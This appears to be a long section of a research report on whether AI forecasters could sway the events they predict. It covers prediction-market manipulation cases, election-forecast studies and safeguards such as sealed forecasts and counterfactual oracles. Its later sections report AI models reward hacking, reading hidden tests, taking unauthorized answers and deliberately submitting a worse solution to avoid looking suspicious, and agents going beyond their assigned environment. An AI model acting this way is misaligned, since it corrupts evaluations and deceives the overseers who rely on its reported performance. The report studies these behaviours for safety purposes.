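A published forecast cannot influence the outcome of a question that fails any one of the four conditions. When each condition holds only some of the time, the chance of influence is the product of their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% chance, rather than 10%, that an executive will say "dividend" on an earnings call. If there is a 1% chance that the executive sees the forecast, and seeing the higher number would lead them to add the word one time in ten, the word becomes only 0.1 percentage points more likely. If an assistant shows the executive the forecast,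 the word becomes ten percentage points more likely.

People's response to a prediction can also make it more or less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can make the prediction self-fulfilling. A prediction that a discharged patient will soon be back can be self-defeating, because the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

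The table ranks eight types of question by how easily a forecast could influence the outcome, assuming that the people who can affect it read the forecast. The ranking is a judgment based on the cases below. The top and bottom are fairly clear, but the order in the middle is debatable.

| Question type | Example | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a speech or earnings call | Will Google say "dividend" on its next call? | Self-fulfilling | One speaker can say the word at no cost |
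| Prices | What will hogs cost in China on a given day? | Self-fulfilling, often briefly | Traders can react within minutes, but only small markets move far |
| Epidemics | How many Ebola cases will there be by early next year? | Self-defeating | Governments and the public try to prevent a bad outcome |
| Company announcements | Will OpenAI file for a stock-market listing by mid-March? | Either | A few executives decide, but they rarely change major plans over a forecast |
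| Elections | Who will win a Senate seat? | Self-defeating if the leader's supporters stay at home | Many voters see forecasts, but few races are close enough |
| Conflict | Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026? | Either | A few leaders decide, but the stakes are high and they have better information |
| Sport | Will Shimizu S-Pulse beat V-Varen Nagasaki? | Almost no effect | Both teams are already trying to win |
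| Weather | How hot will Dallas get on 18 April? | No effect | Nobody can change the weather by the next day |

### What a speaker will say

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by listing the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during the call. Armstrong later wrote that the list was a spontaneous joke, prompted by a link a colleague had posted in a chat. A Coinbase spokesperson told Legal Sports Report that the company prohibits employees from contributing to prediction markets about Coinbase.

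All four conditions held. Armstrong saw the market, still had time to speak and could settle the question alone. He also found it funny, so he didn't need a financial motive.

However, this case is stronger evidence that asking a question can influence the outcome than that a forecast can. Armstrong apparently said the words because people had bet on them, not because of the odds. If the odds made no difference, a forecaster would have gained nothing by publishing an exaggerated number. The number affects the outcome only if the speaker reacts to it, for example by trying to confirm a confident forecast or to embarrass the forecaster.

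The Google question in *FutureWorld* has the same weakness. Its options include "Banana", "CAPTCHA" and "Dividend". An executive would probably hesitate to mention a dividend, because that could move the share price, but could say "banana" without consequences for the company.

### Decisions and measurements that one person controls

In February 2026, George Santos, a former US congressman, bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos*, reports the CFTC's findings. Santos first bet that he would attend, and made about $3,500 after asking his followers on social media which suit he should wear. When bad weather threatened his travel plans, he spent more than $8,500 on over 23,000 No shares, roughly 37 cents each. After his flight and train were canceled, he kept telling the public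 that he would attend, which pushed up the price of Yes. On the night of the speech, he announced that he was watching it from an airport.

Santos agreed to pay $35,000 and accepted a three-year trading ban without admitting wrongdoing, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). His posts moved the price, but he seems to have missed the speech because of the weather. The case shows how easily someone can mislead a market about their own plans, but it is not a clear example of a bettor changing the outcome. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* notes that some exchanges ban people from trading on events they can influence, whether or not they use that influence.

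Even when nobody controls an event, a question about it may be settled by a measurement that somebody can change. Polymarket used one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle its daily contracts on the temperature in Paris. Twice in April 2026, users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes there. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the national weather agency, Météo-France, filed a complaint about tampering. Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual April amount, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another Paris airport (Allyn, 2026).

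The tampering was still only suspected when these reports appeared. If it happened, somebody changed the answer to the question by altering the temperature reading. A published forecast could not have done this on its own, so weather stays at the bottom of the table. But a forecaster that can act could change the answer to a temperature question if it were able to tamper with the thermometer.

Conflict questions often resolve on news reports, so bettors who can't affect an event can still try to intimidate the journalists who report on it. A June article in Fortune (2026) mentions death threats from gamblers to a journalist who was reporting on an Iranian missile attack on Israel.

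A published forecast might affect the conflict itself. A trusted warning of an attack could prompt the target to strengthen its defenses, deterring the attacker, or it could prompt the target to strike first. But governments have their own intelligence and much more at stake than a forecaster's reputation, so an ordinary public forecast is unlikely to change their plans. Some smaller diplomatic decisions may be easier to influence. One *FutureWorld* question is whether President Trump will visit North Korea by 30 April, which depends mainly on two leaders.

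The CFTC's concern about events that one person controls extends to sport. In March 2026, a staff advisory discouraged exchanges from offering contracts on a single player's statistics. These are easier to manipulate than the result of a match, because a footballer who wanted to confirm a forecast could take an extra shot without much affecting the score. Regulatory Oversight (2026) argues that the principles behind the advisory would also seem to rule out contracts on war and assassination, because an exchange cannot prevent manipulation of such events.

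### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections are the best-studied case. Voters see forecasts and care who wins, but each has only one vote, so a forecast has to affect many people to change the result. It might do so by making the outcome look certain, which gives supporters on either side less reason to vote.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, used an online game to test whether election forecasts affect voting. They gave each of 1,171 people $15 and randomly assigned them to one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, then decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability of winning was 20 points further from even odds, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points further. The projected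 vote share had no detectable effect.

A separate survey of 4,151 people suggests why probabilities have more effect than vote shares. Some participants read that a Senate candidate who shared their views had an 87% chance of winning. Others read an equivalent forecast, that the candidate would get 55% of the vote. On average, the first group expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, and the second expected 56.5%. Some people apparently mistook the chance of winning for a share of the vote, and many others took it as a sign of a landslide.

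Lower turnout doesn't by itself change who wins. If turnout falls by the same proportion on both sides, the leader still wins by the same percentage margin. In the game, there was no sign that a forecast affected the leading and trailing teams differently.

Suppose 51% of potential voters support the leader, 49% support the opponent, and 60% of each group normally votes. If a lopsided forecast cuts turnout by 3.4 points among the leader's supporters only, the leader's two-point lead becomes a loss of almost one point. Westwood and his coauthors give reasons to expect the effect to differ between the two groups. In their survey, probabilities increased people's certainty most when their preferred candidate was ahead. Websites that published such forecasts in 2016 also had mostly left-leaning audiences, so Hillary Clinton's supporters were more likely to see that she was the favorite.

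The main evidence against a large effect comes from real elections. In *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), researchers showed voters genuine polls before the 2010 elections for state governor. Some voters saw the poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates, and others the one with the widest. The polls changed how close voters thought the race was, based on data from about 6,700 of them, but official records showed no relationship between these beliefs and whether they voted.

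In 2014, the researchers sent postcards with similar information to about 80,000 households. Turnout did not differ significantly between people who were shown a close poll and those who were shown a less close one. The results rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from the close poll.

If the leader's supporters were 0.8 points less likely to vote and other voters' turnout stayed the same, the two-point lead in the example would shrink to 1.3 points. The same change would be enough to explain Clinton's 0.2-point loss in Michigan in 2016, but not her 1.2-point loss in Florida.

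Westwood and colleagues object that nobody can check whether people read the postcards. This is a fair criticism of the 2014 experiment but not of the 2010 one, in which participants saw the polls on a screen and updated their beliefs. A better objection is that the field experiments used polls, and vote shares had no effect in the online game either. None of these experiments showed probabilities to voters in a real election. Probabilities might have more effect than polls, but a choice that costs a dollar in a game is weak evidence about voting out of habit or a sense of duty.

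More certain information may have a larger effect. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were published. But Gerber and colleagues point out that politicians and parties may also have campaigned differently then.

The same lack of evidence has come up in US courts. When the CFTC tried to block Kalshi's election contracts, it warned that market odds could affect fundraising, morale and turnout. An appeals court found too little concrete evidence to put Kalshi's lower-court win on hold while the case continued, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. The court left open the possibility that better evidence could change its view.

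A forecast can also change an election by influencing one powerful reader. Shortly before the 2016 election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau had reopened its investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that Clinton would win had been a factor in the decision, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a LessWrong post. Nobody knows how much published forecasts contributed to that assumption, but if they did, their effect on Comey may have mattered more than their effect on turnout.

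### Prices and economic forecasts

On election night in 2018, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly raised the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives to 60%. Around the same time, the Republicans' price on PredictIt, a prediction market, rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts influence markets. They cite financial experts who thought the jump in yields was unlikely to be random, because little else was happening at the time.

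The timing fits, but the error in FiveThirtyEight's model came from partial vote counts that traders could also see, so some of them may have made the same mistake independently. The movement was also small and short-lived, so it could have changed the answer to a question about bond yields that evening only if yields were already very close to the threshold.

Prices in small markets move more easily. In 2017, an unknown organization called Delphi Analytica published an apparently fake poll of Michigan's Senate race that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. On PredictIt, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* suggests that the poll may also have led Kid Rock to consider a run more seriously. He shared the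 results and later said he would take a "hard look" at the idea, but he never ran.

A question about Stabenow's share price that day would therefore have been easy to influence, while one about who would win the election more than a year later would not. A question about whether Kid Rock would run falls in between, because it depended on one person, who had seen the number and liked it.

Forecasts influence an outcome most directly when the question resolves on the forecasts themselves. Metaculus has had "self-resolving" questions, whose answers depend partly on what users predict, and a commenter on the same post reports at least one instance of manipulation.

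There is less evidence on slower economic effects. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a default. The higher payments then make a default more likely. This mechanism is plausible and similar to the case of the retailer whose suppliers demand payment in advance, but the example doesn't show how strong the effect is.

### Epidemic forecasts

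Unlike most forecasters, people who publish epidemic forecasts often want to prevent what they predict. In the summer of 2014, a widely reported forecast was that there could be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The actual number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a later assessment that the forecast was a "call to arms" and helped trigger the international response.

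If so, the forecast met all four conditions. Governments saw it, feared the outcome, had months to act and could slow the epidemic. But this is one case without a comparison group. Governments might have responded to the rising death toll anyway, and nobody knows how much the forecast added. The response also didn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast described what would happen without further intervention.

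A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy could score better with a reassuring forecast than with an alarming one that prevents the outbreak, as in Boeken and colleagues' stylized epidemic. Epidemics rank below prices mainly because an effective response takes weeks and a forecast needs official backing or wide publicity to trigger one.

### Persuasion by written reasons

AI forecasters usually write an explanation as well as a probability. Bright Line Watch, for example, publishes each system's reasoning along with its forecasts. A well-argued explanation might change what readers do even if the probability alone would not.

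A model could use its explanation to argue openly for an outcome, or it could slip slanted remarks into an otherwise neutral one. An operator would notice open advocacy much more easily.

Either way, the explanation is a fixed text that can't answer a reader's objections, so it may persuade few people. People also don't always do what they say they will. In the Westwood survey, about 93% of participants said they would vote regardless of which forecast they saw, but people in the game voted less when the result looked certain and voting cost money.

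An explanation's influence also depends on how many people read it and who they are. Suppose an explanation raises its readers' support for a policy by 20 points, but only one voter in a thousand reads it. Average support then rises by 0.02 points, far too little to change most votes on the policy. If the readers include the three undecided members of a committee, the same explanation could decide the outcome.

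### Reach and shared models

A single forecast among many has little effect. If a reader averages 100 forecasts and one is exaggerated by 20 percentage points, the average moves by only 0.2 points. Most tournament entrants therefore have little chance of influencing events, since few people outside the tournament will look at their individual forecasts.

Some forecasts reach a much larger audience. Westwood and colleagues counted about 16 mentions of election probabilities a day on US cable channels during the 2016 campaign. People also posted about 282,000 tweets linking to the main forecasts, ten times as many as linked to the main collections of polls. Kalshi has since made deals to supply its odds to CNN and CNBC, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports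 a poll of 1,000 likely voters in which more than a third said they bet on prediction markets or checked the odds. That figure should be treated with caution because the poll was done for Paradigm, a crypto investment firm with a business interest in the subject.

Election officials have started to prepare for the effects of market odds, with plans to teach the public that the odds are not polls or vote counts (Fortune, September 2026). Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* reports the concern that odds could discourage people whose candidate is behind. The field experiments suggest that this effect will usually be small, but they tested a few messages, not months of odds on television.

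AI assistants could spread a forecast widely without anyone publishing it. Suppose a million depositors privately ask the same assistant whether their bank is likely to fail. If it tells each of them the chance is 30%, they may react much as if a newspaper had printed the number on its front page. Outsiders would not see the forecast, and the bank might not know why its customers were leaving.

Using several forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. If ten forecasters each have a typical error of five points and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 1.6 points. If all ten run on the same model and make the same error, the average is still off by five points. Many commercial forecasters use the same few general-purpose models, so agreement among ten services may be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. Harford (2026),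 in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, warns that if a few very powerful companies own the most trusted forecasting systems, they could also use forecasts to shape events.

### How many questions are exposed?

A published forecast could have practically no effect on the outcomes of most tournament questions, such as those about Tesla's deliveries. It would also change very few outcomes of the template questions that make up half of ForecastBench.

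Political prediction markets include more questions that are exposed to influence. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) classified 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races. Only 55% were about who would win, compared with 92% in the previous cycle. The rest covered turnout, margins of victory, endorsements, candidacy announcements and the order of finish in primaries. Endorsements and candidacy announcements depend on one person's decision, but turnout and margins don't, so the share of markets that one person could decide is below 45%, probably well below.

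The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 87% of these markets held less than $10,000, so a modest bet could move the odds. The markets' small size does not make the elections any easier to change.

No public question list shows what share of forecasting tournament questions depend on one person or a small group. As a rough guess, if a fifth of ForecastBench's market questions did, and none of its template questions, about a tenth of the benchmark would be open to influence. Even on those questions, the forecast usually wouldn't reach anyone able to act on it. In the earnings-call example, where the executive had a 1% chance of seeing the forecast, raising the forecast by 80 percentage points made the executive 0.1 percentage points more likely to say the word. That is an influence strength of about 0.001. Even at 0.02, a developer would need more than 100 million questions to detect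 the benefit of shading forecasts.

That low figure depends on who reads the forecasts. A company that sells forecasts to executives and officials may be sending them predictions about their own decisions. The chance that those customers see the forecast is close to 100%, which raises the strength of influence in the same example to about 0.12. Such a company has good reason to filter these questions out of live training, even if they are a small share of the total.

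## Behavioural evidence: whether trained models act to raise their own score

A model that could easily influence the outcome of a question might not do so. An ideal score-maximizer would do so whenever it would raise its expected score. Trained language models are not ideal maximizers, so we have to observe them to find out what they do.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would give a language model a forecast or a bet on an undecided event and a way to affect that event, then record whether the model used it. A search of research preprints found no such test, but it did not cover news reports or company blogs, which may describe one.

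Existing forecasting and trading studies don't show whether trained models would act to raise their own score, because the models either forecast past events or had few tools for affecting live ones. The absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that models wouldn't try to influence events. Hudson did train models that learned to make manipulative predictions, but only in a toy environment.

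### Toy learners that changed their own future data

The closest positive result involves much simpler systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners whose actions affected the data they would receive later. In one test, the learner played a small game resembling a prisoner's dilemma against its future self. One action reduced its reward in the current round but improved its position in the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so the learner had no direct reason to choose that action.

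Some learners still chose to improve their own later rounds under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that did this had higher totals when the program compared them, so the program copied them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes led to this behavior without a population. In a simulated recommendation service, learners improved their results by changing their users.

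The experiment shows the selection effect that could arise when a company keeps whichever version of a forecaster has the best live record. But the toy learners acted thousands of times in a tiny world where influence was easy and immediately rewarded. A forecaster gets few chances to influence an event and weak feedback when it does.

Later research has shifted to language models and has mostly examined a different way to raise a score, which is to exploit or please the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward).

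### Forecasting models that exploited flaws

Two of these studies involve forecasting. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. At first they used reinforcement learning alone, which led to incomplete reasoning and consistent reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend). To address this, they fine-tuned the model on examples of written reasoning before reinforcement learning. The best version that explained its answers was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

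The benchmark results already existed, so the model could not have changed them. Its reward hacking was probably closer to the gibberish that Turtel and colleagues had to suppress than to an attempt to influence an outcome.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analyzed simulated data and judged whether investment returns were predictable. The researchers had generated the data by resampling, so some random shocks appeared more than once. One agent, Terra, submitted some forecasting models that exploited these duplicates. This happened in 19 runs with neutral instructions and 17 with a sentence suggesting that prediction would work, but in only five with a sentence suggesting that it wouldn't.

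Terra may not have intended to cheat, because an ordinary search for whatever fits the data best could find the duplicates. The drop to five runs may mean that the agent searched less hard when it expected to find nothing. Either way, a flaw in the test made the forecasts look better than they were, and the number of affected runs depended on one sentence in the instructions.

### Agents that went after the tests and the answers

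There is more evidence from outside forecasting. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects similar examples from commercial models. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had gone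 beyond their assigned environment in July, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Something similar to the Mythos case could happen in forecasting. A model that found the file of recorded resolutions could answer 85% whenever it knew the answer was Yes, and its record would look excellent but still plausible.

All these models raised their scores by getting at the tests, the answers or the reward, and none did so by changing an outside event that the score was meant to measure. Reading a file takes one step and works immediately, while persuading a company to make an announcement takes several steps and may fail. A forecaster that started to raise its score improperly would therefore probably look up or alter the recorded answers before it tried to influence events.

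### Testing whether a model follows its grader

These examples don't show how a model will behave when its circumstances change. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Archived forecasting questions have the same problem.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

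1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of articles, memos and other documents. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer, but not how AI models respond, so a model could not simply copy the behavior.
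3. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on each set of documents.
4. Both copies then did the same coding task, in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

The two copies differ only in what they have learned about each side's preferences. If they behave differently, and each does what it has learned that the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

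The test works only if the two sides disagree. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and the models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted.

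They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for all three. They then applied it to early and late versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

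| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain why the difference grew. Before any of this fine-tuning, the late version already behaved as if finishing was what counted, breaking the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing.

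A second set of tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two of these other three against each other, the results changed much less during training.

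An operator who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed some cases of this behavior. In tests targeting it, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The main results come from one training run, and from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. The documents could also have made one authority more persuasive than another in some way the researchers overlooked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make models follow the grader more.

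### How a habit can spread without being the target

A habit can become more common in training even if the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a habit that is visible in the model's output, the equation is:

change in the habit's average level = Cov(ω, s)

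Here s measures how much of the habit a response contains, and ω is the factor by which a training update changes that response's probability. Suppose 20% of a forecaster's rollouts discuss how the question will be scored, and an update makes those rollouts 10% more likely. The covariance of s and ω is 0.02, so the share rises to 22%. For the share to rise, these rollouts only need to earn higher rewards on average than the others, for whatever reason.

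Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. A simple, objective reward can therefore teach a model to defer to what it is told. A small model that is bad at arithmetic probably earns more reward by copying a suggestion that is right half the time than by calculating.

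The equation also qualifies the earlier argument that archived training cannot reward influence. If the most thorough rollouts make the best forecasts and also happen to send the most messages, training would make sending messages more common, even though the messages had no effect. Restricting the model to tools that can only search and read prevents this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

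An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explain why. In each training environment, a rollout either reasons about the reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. If reasoning about the reward carries over between environments, each new environment reinforces it further. In the simulations, this reasoning could become dominant even if it was very rare at first, given enough different environments.

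This result assumes that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average, and that this reasoning transfers at least as well as the specific skills. A commenter objected that the toy model should account for how hard each skill is to learn, and that arithmetic also transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. The author considers the details less important than the general hypothesis, which still needs to be tested in experiments.

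Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may favor a single goal that applies everywhere. It adds that a model with a secret long-term plan would need extra reasoning that is never used in training and might fade. On this view, training is more likely to produce a forecaster that simply pursues its score than one that forecasts well to gain power later.

### The case that narrow training is safer

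Forecasters differ from the coding agents in these studies in ways that should make them safer. They do one kind of task, and the reward is usually the same short formula on every question. A coding agent can benefit from working out what each new set of hidden tests checks, but a forecaster that already reports its honest estimate gains little more from thinking about the Brier score. In the *Physics of RL* model, reasoning about the reward takes over in a single environment only if it starts out more effective than the task-specific skill or improves faster, and neither seems likely in forecasting.

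Training on resolved questions also rewards a model only for the right probability, whereas training it to please a human or AI judge may teach it to write what sounds convincing. Developers lose this advantage when they replace outcomes with a rubric, as both UniPat and Chai and colleagues do, because another language model then does the grading.

Forecasting encourages a model to study a question's resolution criteria and the source that will settle it, as good forecasters do. The winning bot in Metaculus' spring tournament, for example, used a web browser to read the relevant pages. This is legitimate research, but the model also learns from it exactly which web page, official or measurement determines its score. It could use that knowledge if it later gets a tool that can act on one of these.

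### The case that a general model brings its habits along

Companies rarely train forecasters from scratch. Mantic started with gpt-oss-120b, which Højmark and colleagues also tested. They found a shift of 33 percentage points in favor of the grader in the unmodified model, and 86 points in a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These tests used coding tasks and did not include Mantic's forecasting version, so the numbers may not carry over. But a developer who starts with gpt-oss-120b cannot assume that its behavior is unaffected by how its work is graded, and training it on a few thousand archived questions puts little pressure on that behavior to change.

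Narrow training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI describes research in which models trained to write insecure code or cheat in realistic scenarios behaved badly in unrelated settings, and reports that improvements in alignment can spread in the same way. Forecasting practice could plausibly help, since it rewards models for reporting uncertainty honestly. Training with leaked answers is more worrying because it rewards something much closer to cheating.

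Most tournament bots and trading agents described so far are general commercial models with a prompt and some tools. They have had no forecasting training, so arguments about narrow training don't apply to them.

Nobody has tested whether a model that seeks a higher score would try to influence the events it forecasts, so it is unclear how much this evidence matters for outcome influence. In the promise experiment, the dishonest action was the direct way to finish the task. To influence an event, a forecaster would have to notice that its score depends on the event, find someone or something it could affect, and expect this to work better than forecasting. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, so a model that follows the grader when it writes code might not do so when it forecasts.

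Deliberate influence therefore seems unlikely from a forecaster that can only read and was trained on past events, and tampering with answers is the more realistic concern. A general agent with a trading account, an email tool and instructions to maximize profit is much more like the coding agents that cheated. Its operator should expect it to try an improper shortcut in at least some runs if one is easy to find.

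## Safeguards in data, timing and tools

An operator can remove a model's reward for influencing events without knowing whether the model would ever try. The operator has to cut the causal path from what the model writes or does to the outcomes that determine its score. It can do this by choosing the training questions, delaying publication or limiting the model's tools. Each measure cuts the path at a different point, and each reduces the amount of data, the model's skill or its usefulness to customers.

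### Training only on past events

The simplest rule is to score a model only on events that were over before it made its forecast. The rule must also apply when choosing between finished models, as Bengio and colleagues require. A company that follows it can still publish and sell forecasts, but cannot use the model's live track record to decide which version to keep. The published forecasts can still influence events, but the model gets no reward if they do.

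The main drawback is a shortage of fresh questions. *Do Your Own Research* used only Polymarket questions that met several conditions, including at least $5,000 in trading, which left 2,378 for training and testing combined. An operator has to replace most of its questions whenever it switches to a newer base model.

Archives also record the effects of earlier forecasts, which is a known problem in medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If researchers later refit the score to these patients' outcomes, the warning signs look less dangerous than they are, and the new score may be too low for the women who most need treatment. Similarly, if a company's warnings prompt mediators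 to rescue failing ceasefires, its next model will learn that such ceasefires usually hold, which is true only while somebody keeps issuing the warnings.

Repeated refitting may settle on a score that is stable but not necessarily useful. In another of their examples, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. A score of 30% can be stable because it leads to mild treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% untreated risk warrants.

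Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary best practice, and researchers refit the score on their data alone. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one of their two methods gives a best size of 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and the other gives 13,313, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. Under a common assumption about how accuracy improves with data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

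### Sealed forecasts

Sealing means that the operator hides every forecast it will use for training from anyone who could affect the event, until the question resolves. The operator can then train on open questions, whose answers cannot leak, without letting readers react to the forecasts it scores. Like the use of past events, sealing makes the Brier score proper again.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that the operator can let people see the question as long as the model's answer stays isolated until scoring. A question can change an event by itself, as the Coinbase call showed, but this effect is the same whatever the model forecasts, so it does not favor one forecast over another.

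Customers cannot use a forecast that stays sealed until the event is over. A research group that publishes nothing can seal all its forecasts without losing anything, but a company that sells forecasts has to choose which ones to withhold, and how it chooses affects what the model learns.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose choosing at random which answers to reward. They assume the worst case, an extremely intelligent oracle that would manipulate its readers if this increased its reward. The oracle answers every question, but with a small probability an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

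*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a chain of arrows from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. Fixing the reward at zero when people read the answer removes the second arrow, and keeping the answer secret when it counts towards the reward removes the first. Either way, the oracle cannot increase its reward by using its answer to change the world.

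With GRPO, giving every attempt at a published question zero reward has the same effect as leaving the question out of the update.

Paul Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, recommends making the random choice after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave one way on scored questions and another way on the rest. An operator that always sealed the sports questions would lose this protection, because the model could learn to treat sports questions differently from political ones.

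Suppose an operator seals 5% of 500 daily questions. The 25 sealed questions supply all the reward, and the operator publishes the other 475 forecasts without scoring them for training. *FutureWorld* could not retrieve about 36% of its answers on time. At that rate, only about 16 of the 25 would be usable. The table shows how long it would take to collect as many usable questions as the original system did in eight days.

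| Share sealed | Sealed per day | Published per day | Usable for training per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 475 | 16 | 160 |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | 64 | 40 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 161 | 16 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 322 | 8 |

Forecasting more questions would shorten the wait. *FutureWorld* has about 2,047 candidate questions a day after filtering and uses only 500. An operator could forecast 950 of them, seal a random half and still publish 475. This would yield about 306 usable results a day, nearly as many as the original setup, but would take almost twice as much computation. The extra questions would be less varied, because *FutureWorld* chooses its 500 partly to avoid near-duplicates.

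### What an unread forecast predicts

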